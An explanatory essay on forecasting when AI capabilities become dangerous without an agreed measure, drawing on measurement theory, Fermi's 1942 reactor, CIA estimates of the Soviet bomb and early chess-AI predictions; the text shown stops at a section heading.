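# Forecasting when an AI capability becomes dangerous if the capability has no agreed measure

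## What a forecast of a threshold crossing needs

A threshold forecast is a prediction that something will reach a stated level by a stated date. Demographers forecast the year a country's population will pass 100 million, and doctors forecast the week a patient will be strong enough for an operation. Since about 2023, AI companies and researchers have tried to forecast when AI systems will gain dangerous abilities, such as guiding an untrained person through producing a chemical weapon.

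The dates matter because several AI developers have made what Karnofsky (2024), in *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI*, calls if-then commitments. If a model has a certain capability, the company must have certain protections in place, and it will delay the model if it does not. Some of these protections take a lot of preparation. One of Karnofsky's examples is preventing a skilled attacker from stealing a model's weights (the numbers it learned in training). A company that starts this work only when the capability appears will probably be late, so someone has to guess the date in advance.

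Forecasters mostly get their dates in one of two ways. Trend extrapolation fits a curve to past measurements and finds when it reaches the level in question. Expert elicitation collects dates or probabilities from specialists in a structured way. Both need a measure of the capability. Without one, extrapolation has no numbers to fit, and specialists who give dates for "human-level AI" may have different things in mind. They are then answering different questions, and averaging their answers does not fix that.

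### Four parts, any of which can be missing

Suppose a girl wants to ride a roller coaster that requires riders to be at least 140 centimetres tall, and her parents want to know when she can. The target is the capability or event whose date they want to forecast, in this case her admission to the ride. The scale is the set of numbers they use to track progress toward the target, in this case her height in centimetres. The threshold value is the point on the scale at which she reaches the target, which is 140. The resolution is the procedure that decides whether the event has happened, in this case an attendant checking her height with a measuring bar. She is 128 centimetres tall and grows about 6 centimetres a year, so her parents forecast that she can ride in two years. If the forecast is wrong, everyone will agree on how wrong it was.

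The example is easy because the park's engineers had already done the hard part, which was choosing what to measure. They care about whether the lap bar will hold a small rider. Nobody can measure that at the gate, so they chose height as a proxy, meaning a measurable quantity that stands in for one people can't measure directly.

Other questions about the same girl are harder. "When will she be grown up?" has a vague target. Her relatives can agree on her height, school marks and bedtime and still disagree about whether she is grown up. "When will she ride a bicycle to the end of the street?" has a clear target, but nothing tracks progress toward it. She keeps falling off in much the same way until one afternoon she rides. Her parents can still make a forecast without a scale by asking at what age other children learned. "When will she be strong enough to open the medicine cupboard?" has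 a clear target and a decent scale, since grip strength can be measured. But the threshold depends on the catch on the cupboard door. Her parents may not know how stiff it is, and they can fit a stiffer one.

These problems are separate, and solving one does not help solve the others. A better grip meter will not help define "grown up", and a precise definition of cycling will not turn falls into a trend.

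The early safety policies of AI developers set vague thresholds. Karnofsky points to wording such as "meaningfully improved assistance", which two honest evaluators could interpret very differently. He argues that this was tolerable while models failed even easy tests, because such models were far from dangerous under any interpretation. Once models pass the easy tests, different interpretations give different answers. He suggests a "limit eval", the hardest relevant test that anyone could in principle run, such as having a model walk an amateur through a harmless task as difficult as making a weapon. A forecast could use the result of this test as its resolution, although a pass wouldn't prove that the threshold had been crossed. Karnofsky concedes that a model could pass and still not raise the risk outside the laboratory, but he argues that by then there would be no practical way left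 to find out, so the company should act as though the model had the capability.

### Order without distance

Even with a clear target, a forecaster needs a particular kind of scale to extend a trend. The psychologist S. S. Stevens set out the standard classification of scales in 1946, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Measurement in Science* illustrates it with familiar examples. An ordinal scale ranks things but does not give the distances between them. The Mohs scale ranks minerals from 1 to 10 in order of increasing hardness, but the step from 5 to 6 need not equal the step from 9 to 10. On an interval scale, such as degrees Celsius, equal differences in the number mean equal differences in the thing measured. A ratio scale, such as Kelvin, also has a true zero, which is needed for "twice as hot" to mean anything.

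Stevens distinguishes types of scale by how far the numbers can be changed without losing information. An ordinal scale can be renumbered in any way that preserves the order. The numbers on an interval scale can only be shifted by a constant and multiplied by a positive constant, as in converting Celsius to Fahrenheit.

Suppose a laboratory makes coatings that rate 5 on the Mohs scale one year, 6 the next and 7 the year after. A forecaster who draws a line through these points will expect a coating as hard as diamond, at 10, three years later. But the Mohs scale is ordinal, so someone could renumber the minerals, keep them in order, and turn the straight line into a curve that flattens or steepens and gives a different date. The scale therefore can't support the extrapolation, though it can still be used to resolve the forecast, because we can test whether a coating scratches diamond.

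### Lewis's case against a y-axis for AI

Charts of AI progress plot some measure of ability against time, and people read speed and acceleration off the slope. Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that no available measure is an interval scale of capability, so the slopes do not show how fast capability is growing or whether it is accelerating.

Any such chart depends on two inferences. The first is from the score to the skill the test measures, such as answering a set of maths questions. The second is from that skill to what people care about, such as being good at mathematics. The second inference depends on what psychologists call construct validity, the degree to which a test measures the capability its makers say it measures. Loose inferences are enough to rank people. If one pupil gets 6 out of 10 and another gets 4, the first is probably better at maths. But to conclude that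 she is 50% better, both inferences would have to be nearly as exact as physical laws, and nobody thinks they are.

There is no general rule for converting test scores into usefulness. Lewis suggests that for an autopilot, the last fraction of a percent may be all that matters, because a system that crashes one flight in a hundred is worthless. A system for scientific discovery might change the world even if it succeeds only one time in a hundred. Tests also have floors and ceilings. A score of zero seldom means complete inability, and progress that slows near 100% may show only that the test has no harder questions left.

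Lewis also considers more sophisticated measures. Elo ratings, which chess players use, do have real intervals, since a given gap in rating always implies the same odds of winning. But they work because being good at a game is nearly the same as beating people at it, and most of what people want from AI is not a contest. He objects similarly to the time horizon, which is the length of task an AI system completes at a stated success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human.

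His most detailed target is the Epoch Capabilities Index, from the research group Epoch AI. It is a capability index, meaning one score per model, estimated from its results on many benchmarks (standard tests for AI models). The statistical model behind it is

score = σ(α(C − D)),

where C is the capability of the AI model, D the difficulty of the benchmark, α a number for how sharply the benchmark separates weaker models from stronger ones, and σ the logistic function, an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a score between 0 and 1. With α set to 1, a model that scores 27% sits one unit below the benchmark's difficulty, a model that scores 50% sits level with it, and a model that scores 88% sits two units above. So the step from 27% to 50% counts as one unit and the step from 50% to 88% as two. Those distances come from the choice of curve. Lewis notes that Epoch's own paper compared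 the logistic curve with a clipped straight line and found that the two fitted the data about equally well, with R² values (the share of variation explained) of 0.8641 and 0.8683.

Lewis regards this as the smaller problem, since the broad picture stays the same with a different curve. The bigger problem is that the tests change along with the models. Researchers write new benchmarks to tell current models apart, and in 2024 they produced many on mathematics, coding and multi-step reasoning, just as companies released models trained to reason. The index also began rising faster in 2024. Lewis finds that benchmarks from 2024 onward separate models about 1.5 times as sharply as older ones, which could make progress appear to accelerate when it didn't. He calls this far from conclusive, and he is right, because the same pattern would appear if the newer tests really did separate models more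 sharply and the index had corrected for it. Epoch found the acceleration in two of three cross-checks, though Lewis suspects the same distortion in both.

This problem most affects claims that AI is "accelerating" or "hitting a wall", because they are claims about intervals. A forecast that some model will score 90% on a named test by a named date is less affected, because it can be resolved whatever the intervals mean. But someone still has to argue that 90% on the test amounts to danger, and the trend provides no evidence for that. Lewis likewise criticizes forecasters who extend a curve to a chosen value and put off asking what the value means.

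He prefers concrete indicators, such as incidents and insurance premiums for AI as a cybersecurity risk, and economic statistics for AI in general. He admits in a footnote that economic effects lag, which is a real drawback for anyone who wants a warning. He also concedes that people can roughly rank the gaps between levels as well as the levels themselves, so some scales are less distorted than others. That seems enough to tell a large advance from a small one, but well short of what is needed to forecast a date.

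### The same three scores, two dates

A small calculation shows how much a forecast can depend on the intervals. If the best AI system scores 20% on a test, 40% a year later, and 60% a year after that, when will a system score 99%?

The line through the percentages rises 20 points a year, so going from 60 to 99 takes 39 / 20 = 1.95 years, or about 2.

Now take the odds of a correct answer, which are the share right divided by the share wrong. They go from 20/80 = 0.25 to 60/40 = 1.5 in two years, a sixfold rise. A score of 99% means odds of 99, which is another 66-fold rise. The log-odds are the natural logarithm of the odds, and a straight line through them means that the odds multiply by a constant factor each year. The yearly gain in log-odds is ln(6) / 2 = 0.896, the distance still to go is ln(66) = 4.190, and 4.190 / 0.896 = 4.68, or about 4.7 years. (This starts from the latest score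 and uses the average gain. A least-squares line through all three points gives 4.6.)

| Score to reach | Years from now, line through percentages | Years from now, line through log-odds |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 1.0 | 1.1 |
| 90% | 1.5 | 2.0 |
| 99% | 1.95 | 4.7 |
| 99.9% | 2.0 | 7.3 |

The percentage line and the log-odds line nearly agree at 80% but differ widely above 99%, where someone who cares about reliability would set the threshold. Waiting a year would do little to show which is right. The percentage line predicts 80% next year and the log-odds line predicts 79%, but sampling error alone is nearly 2 points on a test of 500 questions.

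A forecaster could justify the percentage line by showing that the questions are spread evenly from easy to hard, that a system answers nearly everything up to its level and nearly nothing beyond it, and that its level rises steadily. The system would then answer the same number of new questions each year until it reached 100%, which the line passes after two years. The log-odds line would be better if the questions were all about equally hard, the system's chance of answering each one followed the logistic curve, and its level again rose steadily. This is close to the Rasch model, which psychologists use to calibrate questionnaires and in which the log-odds of a right answer depend on the person's ability and the item's difficulty.

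Results for individual questions could help decide between extrapolating the percentages and extrapolating the log-odds, and so could past scores on older tests of the same type, where systems have since reached 99%. The three scores slightly favour the percentages, since they lie exactly on a straight line, while the log-odds gains shrink from 0.98 in the first year to 0.81 in the second. This evidence is too weak to rely on. If 3% of the answers in the key are wrong, a system that answers everything correctly will score about 97%, and both forecast dates are meaningless.

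### The thermometer as a reply

The best reply to Lewis's argument, which he raises himself, is that temperature once had no good scale either. The philosopher Hasok Chang described how it got one in *Inventing Temperature* (2004).

In 1693 the astronomer Edmond Halley complained that each workman marked his thermometers by his own standards. People proposed fixed points, which are events that supposedly always happen at the same temperature. NYU's *Inventing Temperature*, a set of lecture notes on Chang's book, lists melting butter, blood heat and the cellars of the Paris Observatory among them. The early instruments were thermoscopes, which give an ordinal scale because they show that one thing is hotter than another. That was enough to check whether a proposed fixed point stayed at the same temperature, and good fixed points then made numbered thermometers possible.

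Even the boiling point of water took work to establish as a fixed mark for thermometers. Jean-André De Luc, a Genevan natural philosopher, spent four weeks shaking a flask to drive the air out of the water, which then reached 112.2°C before it boiled. Granados Mateo recounts in *How scientists made temperature measurable* that the steam above the water, at standard pressure, turned out to be a more reliable mark, though keeping it steady required controlled conditions.

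Two fixed points don't determine the readings between them. Chang's figures, reproduced in NYU's notes on his second chapter, compare thermometers that all read 0 in freezing water and 100 in boiling water. When the mercury thermometer read 50, the alcohol one read 44 and the water one 26. To find out which liquid expanded evenly with temperature, an experimenter needed to know the temperature already. Users of the capability index have the same problem with the logistic curve, because checking it would take an independent measurement of capability.

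In the 1840s, the French experimenter Henri Victor Regnault got further by checking only whether thermometers of the same type agreed with each other. Mercury thermometers failed this test. When an air thermometer read 350°C, mercury in one kind of glass read 354.0 and in another 360.5. Air thermometers filled to different densities stayed within about 0.3 degrees of each other. This gave a reason to trust air over mercury without assuming any theory of heat, though it did not prove that air was right. Kelvin's absolute scale later provided the theory, and experimenters then had to connect it to real gas thermometers. Chang calls this pattern epistemic iteration. People start from a standard they know to be imperfect, use it to build a better one, and then use the better one to correct the first.

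On this view, AI measurement lacks a good y-axis now but may later have one. *Thermoscopes, thermometers, and the foundations of measurement* (2011) recommends temperature as a model for thinking about whether mental attributes are quantities. Joel Michell charged that psychologists assume intelligence and similar attributes are quantities without testing that assumption, and Denny Borsboom and Gideon Mellenbergh answered that Rasch-type models make predictions that data can contradict. Something like Regnault's check also seems feasible for AI. Two teams could independently write tests of the same skill and see whether the gap between models A and B, relative to the gap between B and C, is the same on both.

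Lewis doubts that AI measurement will develop as temperature measurement did. People broadly agreed about hot and cold before they had instruments, he argues, but they disagree wildly about how capable AI is, and AI measurement has few reference points comparable to freezing and boiling. He also says that thermometer liquids all expand more or less evenly, while AI measures produce curves of different shapes. That contrast is too strong, given the water thermometer's reading of 26, and De Luc and others managed to rank the liquids anyway. A harder objection to answer is that even a perfect Rasch scale would measure the odds of answering test questions, and forecasters would still have to infer the capability from those odds.

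An unmeasured quantity can become measurable, as temperature did, but that took about 150 years from Halley's complaint to Regnault's results. A forecaster with a deadline in 2028 has to work with indicators that, like the thermoscope, show change without an agreed scale.

### Compute, capability and risk

Even with a perfect scale of capability, a forecaster would still need to know which value on it is dangerous. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) distinguishes three kinds of threshold that people tend to conflate.

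A compute threshold is an amount of computation used in training. Under the EU's AI Act, for example, a general-purpose model counts as posing systemic risk if its training used more than 10^25 floating-point operations (single arithmetic steps). A capability threshold is a level of ability at which a developer's safety policy requires stronger safeguards. A risk threshold is a limit on the likelihood and severity of harm. Other industries have used risk thresholds for decades. In US aviation, the chance of a failure that would prevent safe flight and landing should not exceed one in a billion per flight-hour.

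Compute is a proxy for capability, and capability is a proxy for risk. Compute is easy to measure and can be forecast before training starts, but it is a poor guide to harm, so the crossing of a compute threshold is the easiest to date and matters least. Risk is what people care about, but estimates of it are still unreliable. Koessler and colleagues therefore recommend using compute to pick out the models that deserve a closer look, using risk thresholds to help companies decide where to set their capability thresholds, and basing decisions mainly on the capability thresholds.

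Capability is only a proxy for risk because harm also depends on how many people want to cause it, whether they can access the model, and how well society defends itself. As an invented example, suppose 1,000 people a year attempt a certain attack and each has a 1 in 10,000 chance of success without AI, so an average of 0.1 attacks succeed each year. The risk threshold is 0.5 successful attacks a year. If all 1,000 people can use an AI model freely, risk reaches the threshold when the model raises each person's chance to 1 in 2,000.

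Now the developer adds a filter that denies help to nine in ten attackers. The 900 without help account for 0.09 attacks a year, which leaves room for 0.41 from the other 100 before risk reaches the same limit. The model can therefore raise the chance for each of those 100 to about 1 in 244, so the dangerous level of capability has risen roughly eightfold. If the police then learn to stop half of the attacks that would have succeeded, that level rises again, to about 1 in 110. If instead the number of attackers doubles, it falls to about 1 in 625.

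Defences also respond to the threat. In Karnofsky's example, early incidents of fraud might push banks to spend more on detection, some of it using the same AI, before the losses grow very large. Koessler and colleagues observed in 2024 that developers mostly asked whether a capability could cause large-scale harm and gave less thought to how likely that was, which can make thresholds stricter than necessary. A threshold can also be too loose. A company that sets its threshold at 1 in 244 is relying on the filter, and if someone publishes a way around it, the dangerous level drops back to 1 in 2,000 that day, even though the model hasn't changed.

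## The atomic bomb, 1939 to 1949

The physicists who built the first nuclear reactor could forecast its start almost exactly because they knew from theory what to measure and which value mattered. In fission, a neutron splits a uranium nucleus, which releases energy and usually two or three neutrons. Some of these split other nuclei, which release more neutrons. Whether the process keeps going depends on the neutron multiplication factor, k, which the University of Idaho's *Neutron multiplication factor* defines as the number of neutrons in one generation divided by the number in the generation before.

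*CANDU Fundamentals* (2004), a text on Canadian power reactors, illustrates this with a first generation of 100 neutrons. If k is exactly 1, every later generation also has 100. If k is 1.05, the second generation has 105, and after 100 generations there are more than 13,000. If k is 0.95, on average fewer than one neutron is left after 100 generations. Physicists call a reactor critical when k = 1. The word describes the balance between neutron gains and losses, not the reactor's power, so a reactor can be critical while producing less heat than a torch bulb.

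A pile of uranium loses neutrons when nuclei absorb them without splitting and when they escape through the surface. A larger pile has less surface relative to its volume, so a smaller share escapes and k goes up. If the materials are good enough, k reaches 1 at some size. The scale therefore has a threshold at 1 that nobody had to choose and whose meaning nobody had to debate.

### A threshold with nothing to measure

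For most of the 1930s, physicists couldn't estimate k for any material. In September 1933 Ernest Rutherford, who had discovered the atomic nucleus, dismissed getting power from atoms as "moonshine". Invention & Technology's *The Atom Bomb Part 1* contrasts this remark with the reactor's success nine years later. Rutherford was judging from experiments in which physicists fired particles at nuclei. A hit could release more energy than the particle had carried, but nearly all the particles missed, so the experimenters put in far more energy than they got out. He was right about that method, but he knew of no reaction that would supply its own particles.

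The Hungarian physicist Leo Szilard read a newspaper report of Rutherford's speech and soon thought of a nuclear chain reaction. If an element released two neutrons whenever it absorbed one, the reaction would spread by itself through a large enough lump. Szilard expected this to work and applied for a patent in 1934, but he didn't know which element would do it and spent years on the wrong candidates. He had a threshold value about five years before anyone knew of a material to apply it to.

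Chemists in Berlin split uranium in December 1938. Szilard later recalled that early in 1939 he and the physicist Isidor Rabi urged Enrico Fermi to take a chain reaction seriously. Fermi called it a remote possibility. When Rabi asked what he meant by remote, Fermi said ten per cent, which Rabi thought rather high for something that might kill them. Fermi knew that uranium could be split, but not how many neutrons each fission releases. Within a few months, teams in Paris and New York had measured the number at about two or more, enough to make a chain reaction plausible. Physicists then no longer had to guess at this quantity, as Fermi had when he made his estimate, though one outcome can't show that ten per cent was a bad estimate.

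### The critical mass

An atomic bomb can use either plutonium, which reactors make from uranium, or uranium-235, a rare form of uranium that splits more readily than the common one. The critical mass is the smallest amount of either material that can sustain a chain reaction in a given arrangement. The first British estimates were for uranium-235. In March 1940 Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls, two refugee physicists in Birmingham, estimated its critical mass at about 600 grams. In July 1941 the MAUD Committee, the British government's panel on the question, reported that a bomb would need about 25 pounds (11 kilograms). The value accepted today for a bare sphere is about 50 kilograms. These figures don't all describe the same arrangement, so the ratios are rough, but the 1940 estimate was too low by a factor of about 80.

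Most of the error came from the fission cross-section, a measure of how likely a passing neutron is to split a nucleus. Nobody had a pure sample of uranium-235 to measure, and Frisch and Peierls assumed that practically every collision would cause a fission, which made their cross-section several times too large. A neutron would then travel only a short way before splitting a nucleus, so a small sphere would be enough to sustain a chain reaction. Because the mass of a sphere grows with the cube of its radius, an error of a factor of only about 4.3 in the radius becomes a factor of 80 in the mass.

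The error had little effect on the conclusion that mattered to the government in 1940, that an aircraft could carry a bomb. Earlier calculations, for ordinary uranium, had suggested a device weighing tons, but an aircraft can carry 50 kilograms of uranium about as easily as one. Such an error matters more in forecasting a date, because someone has to produce every kilogram. The MAUD Committee expected the material for a first bomb by the end of 1943, about two and a half years after its report. The first test came in July 1945, four years after the report. The Committee had no theory comparable to its theory of neutrons for predicting how long it would take to build an industry that no country had built before.

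### Counting neutrons in Chicago

In the autumn of 1942 Fermi's team stacked layers of graphite bricks, many holding lumps of uranium, in a squash court at the University of Chicago. They wanted to know at which layer the pile, later named Chicago Pile-1, would become critical, partly to avoid reaching that point by accident.

They could find out from below the threshold because uranium gives off a few neutrons without any help. Suppose these spontaneous neutrons number S in each generation. They produce kS neutrons in the next generation, k²S in the one after, and so on. If k is below 1, the total settles at

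N = S(1 + k + k² + …) = S / (1 − k).

The US Department of Energy handbook *Reactor Theory (Reactor Operations)* (1993) calculates that a pile multiplies its source by 2.5 when k is 0.6 and by 71.4 when k is 0.986. The count rises steeply towards infinity as k nears 1, so the curve is hard to extrapolate because no point on the vertical axis marks the threshold. The inverse of the count is much easier to use. It is proportional to 1 − k, so it falls to zero exactly when k reaches 1, and a plot of it shows how far away the threshold is.

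Fermi's team refined this slightly by dividing the square of the pile's effective radius, R, by the count at the centre, A. The pile was lopsided, so R was the radius of a sphere that would behave in the same way. The division was needed because a larger pile keeps more of its neutrons, so the count would rise with the square of the radius even if the material could only just sustain a chain reaction at infinite size. R²/A would stay constant as a pile of such material grew, but with better material it would fall to zero at the critical layer.

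Each night Fermi's team left a piece of indium foil near the centre of the pile, and each morning they measured how radioactive the neutrons had made it. *Experimental Production of a Divergent Chain Reaction* (Fermi, 1952) lists the readings in a table. The last column shows where a straight line through each reading and the one in the row above would reach zero.

| Layers built | Count per minute, A | R²/A | Forecast of the critical layer |
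|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 42 | 390 | |
| 25 | 148 | 270 | 47.5 |
| 36 | 470 | 149 | 49.5 |
| 45 | 1,360 | 70 | 53.0 |
| 51 | 4,400 | 25 | 54.3 |
| 54 | 12,400 | 9.5 | 55.8 |

Fermi estimated that the pile would become critical at about the 56th layer. With 25 layers in place, a straight-line forecast would have been about 15% too low, and with 51 it would have been off by less than two layers. The plotted points curve slightly, so every straight-line forecast came out too early, which happened to be the safe direction. The raw neutron counts tripled between layers 45 and 51 and nearly tripled again by layer 54. Someone who saw only those counts would know that growth was accelerating but not at which layer the pile would become critical.

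Before building began, the team had only less exact tests of smaller samples to go on. Smyth's *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes*, the US government's official account of the project, reports that the pile became critical at three quarters of the height that the most cautious estimates required. Much of that gap was deliberate caution. The builders had even enclosed the pile in a tent of rubberised balloon cloth so that they could pump out the air if k fell short. For the materials they used, the sample tests implied an effective radius of about 367 centimetres, and the true figure was 355. Fermi traced the difference to values of k that were too low by 0.003 or 0.004.

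The team stopped at layer 57. Well before the critical layer, they had inserted strips of cadmium, which absorbs neutrons, and once a day they took the strips out to check how close the pile was to critical. On 2 December they drew out the last strip in stages. Fermi was so sure of the result that he sent everyone to lunch when the pile was close to critical. That afternoon the neutron count began to rise and did not level off, which resolved the forecast. With all the cadmium out, k was only about 1.0006 and the count doubled roughly every minute. A small share of the neutrons from fission emerge late, which gave the operators plenty of time to push a strip back in. They shut the pile down at about half a watt.

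The extrapolation worked because the team knew from neutron theory to plot the inverse count and extrapolate it to zero. The forecaster with three test scores in section 1 had no such theory for choosing between percentages and log-odds. The count was a proxy for k, but an equation connected the two. Each new layer was also much like the last, so the trend was unlikely to break, and the team could take a new reading whenever they liked. Because they were laying the bricks themselves, they could convert the layer they forecast into a date.

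### Forecasting someone else's bomb

After Hiroshima, Americans wanted to know when the Soviet Union would have a bomb too. The historian of science Gordin, in *How Long Until Armageddon?*, calls this a much easier question than when artificial general intelligence will arrive. The Americans had one rival to watch and one technology to consider, which they already knew how to build. Their forecasts still ranged from two years to never. Gordin quotes most of the forecasts in the table below. The others appear in *How the CIA Missed Stalin's Bomb* (Steury, 2005), an article by a member of the CIA's history staff.

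| Forecaster | When | First Soviet bomb |
|---|---|---|
| General Leslie Groves, to the House | October 1945 | 1950 to 1965 |
| Leo Szilard | October 1945 | 1951 |
| General Groves, to the Senate | November 1945 | 1960 to 1965, if built in secret |
| Senator Arthur Vandenberg | December 1945 | 1947 |
| Hans Bethe and Frederick Seitz | 1946 | 1951 |
| CIA analysts | October 1946 | 1950 to 1953 |
| CIA analysts | December 1947 | Probably not before 1953 |
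| Arthur Compton | May 1948 | 1952 or later |
| CIA analysts | July 1948 | Mid-1953, or mid-1950 at the earliest |
| British Joint Intelligence Committee | July 1948 | January 1951 |

The Soviet Union tested its bomb on 29 August 1949. Groves, who had run the American project and knew more of its secrets than anyone, had made one of the least accurate forecasts of that date. Gordin finds that people with more secret information tended to give later dates. His explanation is that Groves knew an Anglo-American trust he controlled had bought up 97% of the world's known uranium. Groves was also an engineer who saw the bomb mainly as an industrial problem and had a low opinion of Soviet industry. The physicists had met their Soviet colleagues before the war and thought them perfectly capable. Groves was largely right that uranium and industry would hold the Soviet project back, but he underestimated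 how much Stalin would take from a ruined civilian economy to overcome these obstacles. The physicists' forecasts were closer partly because they had ignored the same obstacles.

### Uranium ore as a proxy

The CIA's Office of Reports and Estimates was responsible for producing the official date. Its nuclear analysts were physicists and engineers, many from the wartime bomb project. They hoped to follow Soviet progress through published papers, but Steury describes how secrecy prevented this. By March 1948 the agency's field staff were reporting that no useful scientific information was coming out of the Soviet Union. The historian Houghton contrasts this work with military intelligence. Military analysts can count tanks and troops, he argues, whereas an analyst of foreign science has to judge what a country's scientists might achieve later. Some evidence of Soviet scientists' ability was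 available, since Time's *Russian Manhattan Project* reports that two RAND Corporation researchers later traced early Soviet atomic work largely through Russian journals in the Library of Congress. But those journals could show only how good the physicists were before the secrecy began, not how far the factories had progressed since.

The analysts therefore measured the supply of uranium, which any bomb project needs. Prewar geological surveys seemed to show how much the Soviet Union had. American ore could contain 50% uranium or more, while Soviet ore often contained 1 or 2%. The Western allies had also restricted exports of equipment that might help to process the ore. The analysts concluded from this that the Soviet project must be small and slow.

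Analysts used the American timetable to estimate when the Soviets could have a bomb. In a report of 1 June 1947, they judged that the Soviets had at best a small pilot reactor, like the one in Chicago in December 1942. The Americans had needed about 31 months to get from that reactor to their first test. Adding 31 months to June 1947 gave January 1950, which the analysts called the "absolute lower limit".

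Steury concludes that American experience did not offer a valid timeline for the Soviet project, because it left out what the Soviets gained from spies, from German scientists and from knowing that a bomb could work. That judgment seems too harsh. The first Soviet reactor started on 25 December 1946. Adding the American interval between first reactor and first test gives early August 1949, about three weeks before the actual Soviet test. A single match may be luck, but it suggests that the analysts erred mainly in judging where the Soviets stood in 1947, the one thing they were using the ore figures to estimate, and secondarily in treating the American pace as the fastest possible.

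They had better evidence about Soviet progress. In December 1946 a chemical engineer at a plant in Bitterfeld, in the Soviet zone of Germany, reported that the plant was making large amounts of very pure calcium, which metallurgists can use to extract uranium metal from ore. By January it was shipping 30 tons a month, while the United States made 3 to 5 tons a year. Nobody could think of a non-nuclear use for so much. Shipping papers from July 1947 showed three rail cars of calcium bound for a Soviet uranium plant, and wartime aerial photographs supported the production figures.

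Steury reports that this much calcium could have yielded up to 60 tons of uranium metal a month. In their June 1947 report, the analysts acknowledged that the calcium pointed to two large reactors, but they rejected the idea because the estimated ore reserves could not support a project of that size. The two proxies disagreed, and the analysts kept the one based on prewar geological surveys, which did not show deposits in the Urals that the Soviets were mining by 1946. The calcium shipments to a uranium plant were much more direct evidence of the Soviet program. One CIA scientist of the time blamed hubris, and Steury suggests that the analysts were used to hard data and distrusted reports from informants.

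In the summer of 1948, the CIA's *Estimate of the Status of the Russian Atomic Energy Project*, a memorandum to President Truman, stated that earlier estimates of Soviet uranium had been too low. It raised the forecast of how many bombs the Soviets could have by 1955, to at most 20 if the first came in 1953 and at most 50 if it came in 1950. But it left the forecast date of the first bomb unchanged, even though the shortage of uranium had been a main reason for expecting that bomb so late.

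### The estimate of July 1949

The last full estimate before the Soviet test came from a joint committee of the CIA, the armed services, the State Department and the Atomic Energy Commission. It repeated the previous year's dates for a Soviet bomb, with mid-1950 as the earliest possible and mid-1953 as the most probable (Burr 2009). A State Department cover note described it as the first estimate to back up earlier educated guesses with reliable intelligence.

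The new intelligence was about heavy water, which some reactors use in place of graphite. The committee had firm proof that the Soviets were producing it on a large scale. If their reactors used only heavy water, the supply would not allow a bomb before mid-1951. The committee had not heard even a rumour of Soviet graphite pure enough for a reactor, but it did not rule out a graphite reactor. It kept mid-1950 as the earliest date because the Soviets seemed to have finished a plant for extracting plutonium. According to the Wilson Center's *The CIA and the Soviet Heavy Water Project*, the plutonium for the first test came from a graphite reactor in the Urals, so the first bomb did not depend on the heavy water production that the analysts had correctly detected.

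According to the State Department note, military planners wanted to be on the safe side, so the estimate was based on the assumption that the Soviets would solve their remaining problems reasonably quickly. Even so, its earliest possible date for a Soviet bomb was ten months after the actual test.

The Americans learned of the test because a different group had prepared for it. In 1947 the Army gave its air force the job of detecting foreign nuclear explosions, and by the spring of 1949 aircraft were routinely collecting dust over the North Pacific. On 3 September a flight from Japan to Alaska picked up radioactive material on its filters. This was the system's 112th alert, and all the earlier ones had had natural causes. Several laboratories examined the samples and agreed that a plutonium bomb had exploded in the last days of August. Burr points out that on 20 September, during this investigation,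 the CIA's analysts issued another paper that gave mid-1953 as the most probable date for a first Soviet bomb. Truman announced the Soviet test three days later.

Nobody on the American side disputed that the Soviet test had settled the forecast, but they could still argue about how wrong it had been. The 1948 memorandum had called mid-1950 "remotely possible" and mid-1953 the most probable date, without giving a numerical probability for either. The CIA's director, Roscoe Hillenkoetter, told Congress in October 1949 that the error was only "a few months". The CIA's *Estimate of Status of Atomic Warfare in the USSR* (1949), a memorandum from the same month, also compares the test only with mid-1950. Senator Brian McMahon then read the most probable date aloud, and the error measured from that date was nearly four years. Another senator called it a "very bad mis-estimate". Congress could have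 told a serious mistake from a reasonable but unlucky guess if the analysts had put the chance of a bomb before mid-1950 at, for example, 2% or 30%, though "remotely possible" sounds closer to 2%.

Willard Machle, the agency's own head of scientific intelligence, complained of an "almost total failure" and blamed ore estimates based on geological reasoning from prewar data. Steury mostly agrees that the fault lay in the analysis, since the information from Bitterfeld was timely, detailed and well supported. He adds that none of the about 80 estimates the office wrote between 1946 and 1949 was devoted to the Soviet bomb. Burr thinks the analysts were too absorbed in the larger question of Soviet intentions, and notes that espionage, which they discounted, saved the Soviets a year or two.

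Gordin puts more weight on what he calls the problem of specification. "Having the bomb" could mean understanding how to make one, running a reactor, testing a device or holding a stockpile, and forecasters seldom said which they meant. Senator Vandenberg's forecast of two years was for working out the science, so it may not have been about a test. Gordin also observes that people who said "five years" in 1945 were still saying it in 1947 and 1949. They could honestly do so because each could have had a different event in mind, and their agreement on a number made everyone more confident than the separate arguments justified. In September 1948 the CIA gave the dates mid-1950, about five years after Hiroshima, and mid-1953, about five years after the forecast itself.

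## Chess champions and the Turing test

Herbert Simon and Allen Newell, two founders of AI research, specified the event they were forecasting, which people who forecast the Soviet bomb seldom did. On 14 November 1957 Simon told a banquet of operations researchers that within ten years a digital computer would be the world's chess champion, unless the rules barred it from competing. He and Newell published the speech as *Heuristic Problem Solving* (Simon and Newell, 1958). Chess had one recognised champion and a settled way of beating him, so it was clear what they had predicted and how to tell whether it had happened. A computer took almost forty years to beat the champion.

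### A clear target and no trend

Conversable Economist's *1957 when machines that think learn and create arrived* (2020) reprints Simon's evidence, which he admitted was sparse. One program had learned to tell the figure 0 from the letter A. Another, which he and Newell had helped write, proved theorems. One computer played "a pretty fair game of checkers", and several others could play rudimentary chess. Nobody had measured how far their chess was from the champion's, or how fast programs were improving. Simon and Newell relied on how fast research seemed to be moving.

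Their critics had no numbers either. The mathematician Richard Bellman mocked them in a *Letter to the Editor*, advising would-be prophets to follow a "Principle of Optimism" and never make negative predictions. He may have had the better instinct, but neither he nor they could show whether ten years was enough.

In 1968 the Stanford computer scientist John McCarthy lost a chess game to David Levy, a strong Scottish player, and said that a program would beat Levy within ten years. Levy bet him £500 that it wouldn't. *The Levy Bet* (Levy and Newborn, 1982) reports that their host, the AI researcher Donald Michie, took half of McCarthy's side of the bet. Levy later wrote that no program was worth playing in a formal match until 1977. The Computer History Museum's *Levy's Bet* quotes him on deciding then to "defend the human race against the coming invasion". In August 1978 he played Chess 4.7,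 the best program of the day, and won 3.5 to 1.5, according to Chesspedia's *Levy David Neil Lawrence (14.03.1945)*.

McCarthy had picked Levy, a much easier opponent than the world champion, and still underestimated the time needed by a factor of two. The program Deep Thought beat Levy 4–0 in December 1989, though he was rusty by then, according to the Chessprogramming wiki.

### The Elo rating

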